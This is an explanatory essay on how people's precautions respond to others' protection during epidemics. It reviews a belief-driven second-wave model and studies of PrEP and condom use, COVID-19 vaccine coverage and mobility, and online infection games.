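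Suppose people believe the epidemic is severe when it is mild. They isolate strictly at first but expect infections to spread through the town anyway, leaving many people immune. Later they conclude that herd immunity has arrived and go back to normal life. But their early caution was more effective than they realized, so far fewer people are immune than they think, and infections rise again. Marlats and colleagues prove that such a second wave can occur even where prevalence would have fallen steadily if people had known the epidemic was mild. It can happen without a new variant, loss of immunity or a change in government rules.

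They illustrate this with two epidemics whose parameters roughly match COVID-19. About 3% of people are infected at the start of the mild epidemic and 17% at the start of the severe one. The true epidemic is mild, but people initially give this a probability of only 25%. From about day 70, they go out more than they would if they knew the truth, and a second peak follows. The error lasts because people are mistaken about the past, and the absence of symptoms gives them little information to correct it.

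Telling people how severe the epidemic is would prevent this second wave, but it doesn't always save lives. If the epidemic is mild and a vaccine arrives on day 100, people who fear the worst isolate strictly through the critical weeks and get the vaccine before they relax too far, so fewer of them die than if they had known the truth. If the vaccine arrives on day 500, more of them die because of the same mistake, since the second wave has time to develop.

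The simulations give the opposite results for the severe epidemic, where telling people reduces deaths if the vaccine comes early and raises them if it comes late. Committing to tell the truth in either case still gives people a higher expected payoff in all the simulations, whatever they believed at the start and whenever the vaccine arrives. It sometimes also leads to more deaths, because people who know their risk choose to isolate less when the burden of isolation seems to outweigh the benefit.

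## What people do when others are protected: the evidence

In the isolation game, Anna goes out more when more of the people around her are protected. To find out whether real people do the same, researchers need to measure the contacts of people who gained no protection themselves when other people's protection changed. If Anna were vaccinated, she might go out more because of her own vaccine, so researchers can't separate this reaction from her reaction to other people's protection in a study that mixes vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

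Researchers also have to rule out other reasons why people's contacts might rise with vaccine coverage. Governments tend to relax their rules as coverage rises. Vaccinated people also start going out, and Anna may follow because she enjoys their company or takes their behaviour as a sign that the danger has passed. Her contacts would then rise even if she never thought about how well protected her friends were.

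Researchers may try to rule out other causes by comparing only places and times with equal numbers of infections. This removes part of the effect they want to measure, because protection makes Anna's contacts safer partly by reducing the number of infectious people.

An ideal experiment would give a vaccine to a random share of people in randomly chosen towns, keep the rules the same everywhere, and record the contacts of everyone else. The studies below all fall short of this in different ways.

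### Condoms and PrEP in Melbourne and Sydney

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), the drugs that protect HIV-negative people, spread very quickly among gay and bisexual men in Australia's two largest cities. Large public PrEP projects began in March 2016 and enrolled more than 10,000 people. In *Community-level changes in condom use and uptake of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis*, Holt, Lea and colleagues (2018) tracked condom use through annual surveys of men at gay venues, at events and online. They analysed responses from 2013 to 2017 from 16,827 men who had had casual partners in the previous six months. By 2017, 24% of the HIV-negative men were taking PrEP.

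For the question here, the men who were not taking it matter most. These are the figures for HIV-negative and untested men with casual partners who did not take PrEP:

| | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the group | 2,646 | 2,986 |
| Always used condoms for anal sex with casual partners | 49% | 40% |
| Sometimes or always had anal sex without them | 30% | 39% |

The remaining fifth had no anal sex with casual partners in either year, so the change was in how many of the others always used condoms.

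Because sex without a condom is a riskier kind of contact, this finding suggests that others' protection and one's own contacts are complements. It also suggests that others' protection and one's own protection are substitutes, since a condom is a form of protection.

The surveys do not follow individual men, and those who start PrEP leave the group in the table. If these men had been the most reliable condom users, their departure alone would have lowered the group's condom use. In 2017, the survey counted 652 men on PrEP who had sex without condoms with casual partners. Adding them back to the group gives 3,638 men. If condom use had stayed at its 2013 level, about 1,770 of these men would always have used condoms, but only 1,190 did. Departures could explain the whole gap only if almost 90% of the 652 would always have used condoms had they not started PrEP. That is unlikely, because PrEP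 is intended for men at high risk of HIV.

The timing is harder to interpret because consistent condom use had already been falling slowly for more than 15 years, as testing and treatment improved. Successful treatment prevents people with HIV from passing it on, so part of this older trend may also be a reaction to other people's protection. Holt and colleagues attribute the recent drop mainly to PrEP because the drop was so sudden. In the full sample, which includes men on PrEP, consistent condom use fell from 42% to 31% between 2016 and 2017, just as PrEP use was rising rapidly.

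But norms were changing at the same time. For *What does PrEP mean for 'safe sex' norms?*, Haire, Murphy and colleagues (2021) interviewed 31 gay men in Sydney between 2015 and 2018 and found that condoms had become less central to the men's idea of safe sex. There was arguably more stigma in not taking PrEP than in taking it. A man who doesn't take PrEP may therefore give up condoms because his friends and partners have, without working out that his risk has fallen. Vogt, writing for a medical news site, quoted the researchers as saying that their data "suggest but don't prove" that men not on PrEP were reacting to other men's use of it.

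A stronger test would compare how the same man behaves with partners who take PrEP and with partners who don't. The surveys couldn't do this because they asked about six months of behaviour as a whole.

The fall in condom use, whatever its cause, did not at first cancel the benefit of PrEP. New HIV diagnoses among men who have sex with men fell by 16% in Victoria and 11% in New South Wales between 2016 and 2017.

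PrEP later spread further in Australia. In *Variations in HIV Prevention Coverage in Subpopulations of Australian Gay and Bisexual Men*, the share of men whose sex with casual partners was covered by some form of prevention rose to 75% between 2017 and 2021, although condom use kept falling. This result combines men on and off PrEP, so it doesn't show how unprotected men reacted. *Progress towards the UNAIDS 2030 HIV prevention target in New South Wales* (2025) covers men in Sydney's community surveys who reported high-risk behaviour. PrEP use among them rose from 3% in 2015 to 67% in 2020 and then levelled off. By 2022 it was clearly lower in areas where few gay men lived.

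These differences would allow a better test. If men react to other men's protection, condom use among men not on PrEP should have fallen most where PrEP spread most, and the fall should have slowed after 2020.

### Vaccine coverage and mobility in 112 countries

COVID-19 vaccines reached countries at different times, which let economists compare them. Auld and Toxvaerd (2021), in *The Great COVID-19 Vaccine Rollout*, combined vaccination counts with Google's data on people's movements in 112 countries from December 2020 to mid-March 2021. They first checked whether the worst-hit countries had received vaccines sooner, which would have distorted the comparison. Rich countries vaccinated faster, but after accounting for income, they found that the severity of a country's epidemic made little difference to how soon it received vaccines.

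In the study's preferred estimates, doses equal to 10% of a country's population led to 13.5% more visits to shops, restaurants and similar places, 5.7% more visits to transit stations, and 0.9% less time at home. Workplace visits did not change measurably, and new cases fell by 26%.

The data are national averages, so Auld and Toxvaerd cannot separate vaccinated from unvaccinated people. But those doses reached at most 10% of the population. If everyone had started with the same number of shop visits and only vaccinated people reacted, each vaccinated person would have had to make 135% more visits to account for the estimate. Many of the first doses went to old people, who had probably been going out less than average. So either unvaccinated people reacted as well, or the estimate includes the effect of something else.

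The second possibility is serious. The result depends on assuming that, without vaccines, visits in each country would have followed that country's own straight-line trend. When Auld and Toxvaerd leave out these trends, vaccination is associated with more visits to parks and transit stations but also with more time at home. Governments that vaccinated quickly also relaxed their rules more. Auld and Toxvaerd adjust for the strictness of these rules, but with a single index that can miss many details.

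Auld and Toxvaerd include a reason for going out that the isolation game leaves out. Anna may be careful partly to avoid infecting other people. Once the most vulnerable are vaccinated, an infection she passes on will do less harm, so she has less reason to stay at home even if her own risk is unchanged.

### Unvaccinated people who live with someone vulnerable

Buckell, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested this second reason on people who had not yet had a vaccine. *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK* uses a large Office for National Statistics household survey, with visits between October 2020 and September 2021. One sample consists of 7,626 adults under 65 with no long-term illness who lived with someone who was over 65 or had such an illness. The researchers followed these adults only until their own first dose.

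There was some evidence that after the last vulnerable person in a household had a first dose, the other members had more physical contact with children and teenagers from outside it. The other nine measures, including home visits, contact with older age groups and working outside the home, showed no meaningful change.

Of the COVID-19 studies here, only this one looks separately at people without protection of their own. If Anna lives with her mother, her mother's vaccine mainly reduces the harm Anna could do by bringing the infection home. It does little to make dinner with Anna's friends safer. The result is therefore evidence against a strong altruistic reaction, but much weaker evidence about how people respond to network immunity. Vulnerable people also got their vaccine early, while strict rules still limited what anyone else in the household could do.

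Buckell and colleagues looked at regional coverage too, in a sample of 501,679 people in England and Scotland. As the share of people with a first dose rose from zero to 25%, the probability that a person had visited another household in the past week rose from 17% to 21%. The probability of physical contact with someone over 70 rose from almost zero to between 10% and 15%.

This sample mixes vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but in a separate analysis of 161,309 adults, the researchers found almost no lasting change in behaviour around a person's own vaccination. If that is right, the increase with regional coverage can't come only from people who had just been vaccinated. Buckell and colleagues conclude that people responded to mass vaccination rather than to their own.

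The effect of coverage is hard to separate from everything else that happened in Britain in the first half of 2021, when lockdown ended. Buckell and colleagues adjust for a separate time trend in each region, but one of their results suggests that this did not fully work. They estimate that the share of working people who commuted by public transport fell from 43% to 7% as coverage rose. Yet the average over the whole survey was only 11%, and a growing sense of safety should have made buses and trains more attractive. The researchers suggest that people who returned to their workplaces preferred to drive.

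### An American cohort with no visible reaction

Liu, Siegler and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of COVID-19 vaccination on change in contact*, surveyed the same 2,403 American adults four times between August 2020 and April 2022. Their average daily contacts rose from 8.4 to 14.7. Among people who completed their vaccination between two surveys, daily contacts rose by about 1.9 more than among people who remained unvaccinated. This is the opposite of the British result on the effect of a person's own vaccination.

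Coverage in a person's county made no visible difference to their number of daily contacts. For every 20 percentage points of coverage, the estimated change was −0.37 contacts a day (95% confidence interval −1.02 to 0.29). Taken at face value, this interval rules out all but a very small increase.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Liu and colleagues relate the level of coverage at each survey to the change in a person's contacts since the previous one. If people adjust once to higher coverage and then keep their new level of contacts, it would be better to compare changes in contacts with changes in coverage. They also control for changes in people's concern about new variants. But someone may worry less because their neighbours are vaccinated, so this adjustment could hide part of the reaction. By the last survey, only 11% of the sample was unvaccinated, so the result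 mainly describes people who were vaccinated themselves.

Comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people at one moment doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups differ in other ways. Unvaccinated people had more contacts than vaccinated people in the American cohort, but fewer in the two German studies from the pandemic used in *Dynamics of contact behaviour by self-reported COVID-19 vaccination and infection status* (2025).

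People who are unvaccinated early in a campaign tend to be waiting for their turn. *Time trends in social contacts of individuals* raises this point about unvaccinated adults in Quebec, where contacts rose for everyone in the spring of 2021 as vaccination and looser rules arrived together. Their own approaching appointment and their friends' vaccinations have opposite effects on their contacts, so a study of people in the queue could find no change even if both reactions were strong.

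### Games with simulated infections

Experiments give researchers much more control. In *Behavioral Responses to Epidemics in an Online Experiment*, Chen, Griffith and colleagues (2013) had two groups of 53 people play a 45-round online game. In each round, healthy players chose whether to spend points on complete protection until the next round. Without it, they caught a virtual infection with a probability of 0.8 times the share of players infected. The infection lasted four rounds, after which players could catch it again. Players earned 0.6 points for each healthy round and 0.1 for each infected round. Protection cost 0.35 points in one group and 0.45 in the other. Players received the value of their points as a gift card.

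At the start of each round, players learned how many had been infected in the previous one. From round 10 on, they protected themselves more when this number was higher, and this response grew stronger over time. When prevalence was 10 percentage points higher, the probability of choosing protection was 4 to 5 points higher in round 10, 9 to 11 points higher in round 20, and 22 to 23 points higher at the end.

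When many players protect themselves, prevalence falls, and the others have less reason to pay for protection. Others' protection therefore substitutes for one's own, as the models predict for complete protection. The evidence is indirect, however, because players saw prevalence but not one another's choices. The researchers randomly assigned only the cost of protection. Prevalence depended on the players' own behavior, and there was only one group for each cost. About a third of the players rarely clicked on anything, and when they didn't click, the game selected the risky action by default.

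The players who did buy protection bought more than their points justified. Suppose that prevalence stays constant and p is the probability of infection in an unprotected round. A player who never buys protection then earns, on average,

(0.6 + 0.4p) / (1 + 4p)

points per round. A player who always buys it earns 0.25 points in the cheaper version and 0.15 in the more expensive one. So in the cheaper version, protection pays only if prevalence is above about 73%, which is more than the infection would reach if nobody protected themselves. In the more expensive version it never pays. Perhaps players disliked being infected even in a game, or disliked taking risks. In either case, the direction of their reactions is more informative than the size.

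People also became less cautious over time when prevalence was low. At a steady prevalence of 20%, the probability of choosing protection fell by 6 to 10 percentage points every ten rounds. This fatigue could mislead researchers in studies outside the laboratory, where vaccine coverage also rises with time. People who are merely tired of being careful may appear to be reacting to other people's vaccines.

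In a newer and much larger experiment, reported in *Disease avoidance threatens social cohesion in a large-scale social networking experiment* (2023), 2,879 participants could choose their contacts. They earned rewards for keeping up relationships and useful positions in a network, and were penalized for each infection. The penalties were fairly low, but avoiding infection still dominated people's decisions. Infections stayed low, and participants ended up with worse positions in the network.

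Participants also avoided healthy people who had infectious neighbours. This is close to the reasoning behind network immunity, where the risk of having Ben to dinner depends on whom he has been seeing. Ben's contacts with infectious people discourage Anna from meeting him, so here other people's contacts and one's own are substitutes. By the same reasoning, participants should be more willing to keep a friend whose neighbours are vaccinated, but that is an inference, not a result of the experiment.

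### Following friends who stay at home

Outside the laboratory, people's contacts often rise and fall together. Holtz, Zhao and colleagues measured this in *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19* (2020). They combined location data from more than 22 million mobile phones in 2,502 American counties, covering 1 March to 18 April 2020, with the number of Facebook friendships between each pair of counties.

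One study compared areas that had introduced stay-at-home orders with areas that had not yet done so, before and after the orders began. If all the other states that a state had ties to introduced orders, its residents visited 13% fewer places. If about 36% of them did so, the effect was as large as that of the state's own order.

Holtz and colleagues used the weather, among other things, to check whether people were reacting to their friends' behaviour and not just to news of the orders. Rain in one county keeps people there at home but has no obvious effect on the danger in a distant county where some of their friends live. If those friends also go out less, shared news about the virus is unlikely to be the reason. They estimated that people in a county visited 5.6% fewer places when people in socially connected counties visited 3.0% fewer.

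That is a surprisingly strong reaction. If every county changed its activity almost twice as much as its friends had, a small drop would grow each time it passed from one county to another, until nobody left home. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size. The estimate may apply only to the changes in behaviour that the weather and the other factors caused, or some of these factors may have affected distant counties directly.

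This evidence suggests that others' contacts and one's own are complements, meaning that people keep more contacts when others do. Infection risk alone would make them substitutes, with people keeping fewer contacts when others keep more. Social benefits could explain part of this pattern among people who live near one another, but not among friends a thousand kilometres apart, who were unlikely to have met or infected one another that week.

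One explanation is imitation, and another is that people learn about the disease from what others do. Suppose going out is worth 1 to Anna but carries a 60% risk of infection, and she would lose 70 if she became severely ill. She believes that 2% of infections are severe, so her expected harm is 0.84 and she goes out. Then she hears that her friends in another city have all stopped going out. She concludes that the disease is worse than she thought and raises her estimate to 3%. Her expected harm is now 1.26, so she stays at home.

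Anna's contacts have fallen along with her friends', but the two are not strategic complements in the models' sense, because her friends' choices changed only her beliefs about what she gains from going out. If she had known the true severity from the start, their behaviour would not have affected her. The difference matters to a health authority because better information would weaken this kind of copying but would not change how much people enjoy one another's company.

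*Interdependent program evaluation* (Zhao, Holtz and Aral, 2021) extended the analysis to the period when states reopened. A state's own reopening increased movement there by 2% to 3%, while the reopening of all other states increased it by another 12% to 21%. The researchers are cautious about treating these figures as causal effects. States with many friendships between them may have similar populations that react to the same news in the same way, and their governments may act at similar times. The data also describe whole counties, so they don't show whether the people who went out more were the ones with friends in reopened states.

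The same problem affects the studies of vaccine coverage. When vaccinated people go out more and unvaccinated people copy them, contacts among the unvaccinated rise with coverage, as they would if people were responding to network immunity. To separate imitation from a response to network immunity, researchers would have to vary what people know about others' protection independently of what they know about others' behaviour. *Effect of local versus global risk and normative information* is the protocol for a trial that comes closer to doing this. Participants in shared settings will play an epidemic game on their phones, and the researchers will vary the information participants receive about infection risk and social norms to see how it affects voluntary quarantine. The trial has no results yet.

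### Signs of fatalism

Fatalism would reverse the usual reaction. Signs of fatalism appeared in both Kerwin's experiment in Malawi and an online experiment during the pandemic.

The average reactions in the studies above were mostly the opposite. Australian men not on PrEP used condoms less as other men's protection increased. Players in Chen and colleagues' game bought more protection when more people were infected. Catching the infection didn't make them give up on protection either. A player who had caught it in half of their unprotected rounds was about 12 percentage points more likely to buy protection than one who had caught it in a quarter.

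But that game could hardly have produced fatalism. Protection fully prevented infection, so it never became pointless, however many others were infected. Players also recovered after four rounds and could be infected again, so they still had reason to protect themselves after an infection.

Averages can also hide a fatalistic minority, most likely among people with very many contacts. The Australian surveys might reveal one, because they ask men how many partners they have had, and more than half of the men with casual partners reported at least six in six months. Other people's PrEP weakens the case for condoms for most men, but it could strengthen the case for a man with so many partners that he had expected to catch HIV whatever he did, because he would now have a real chance of staying uninfected.
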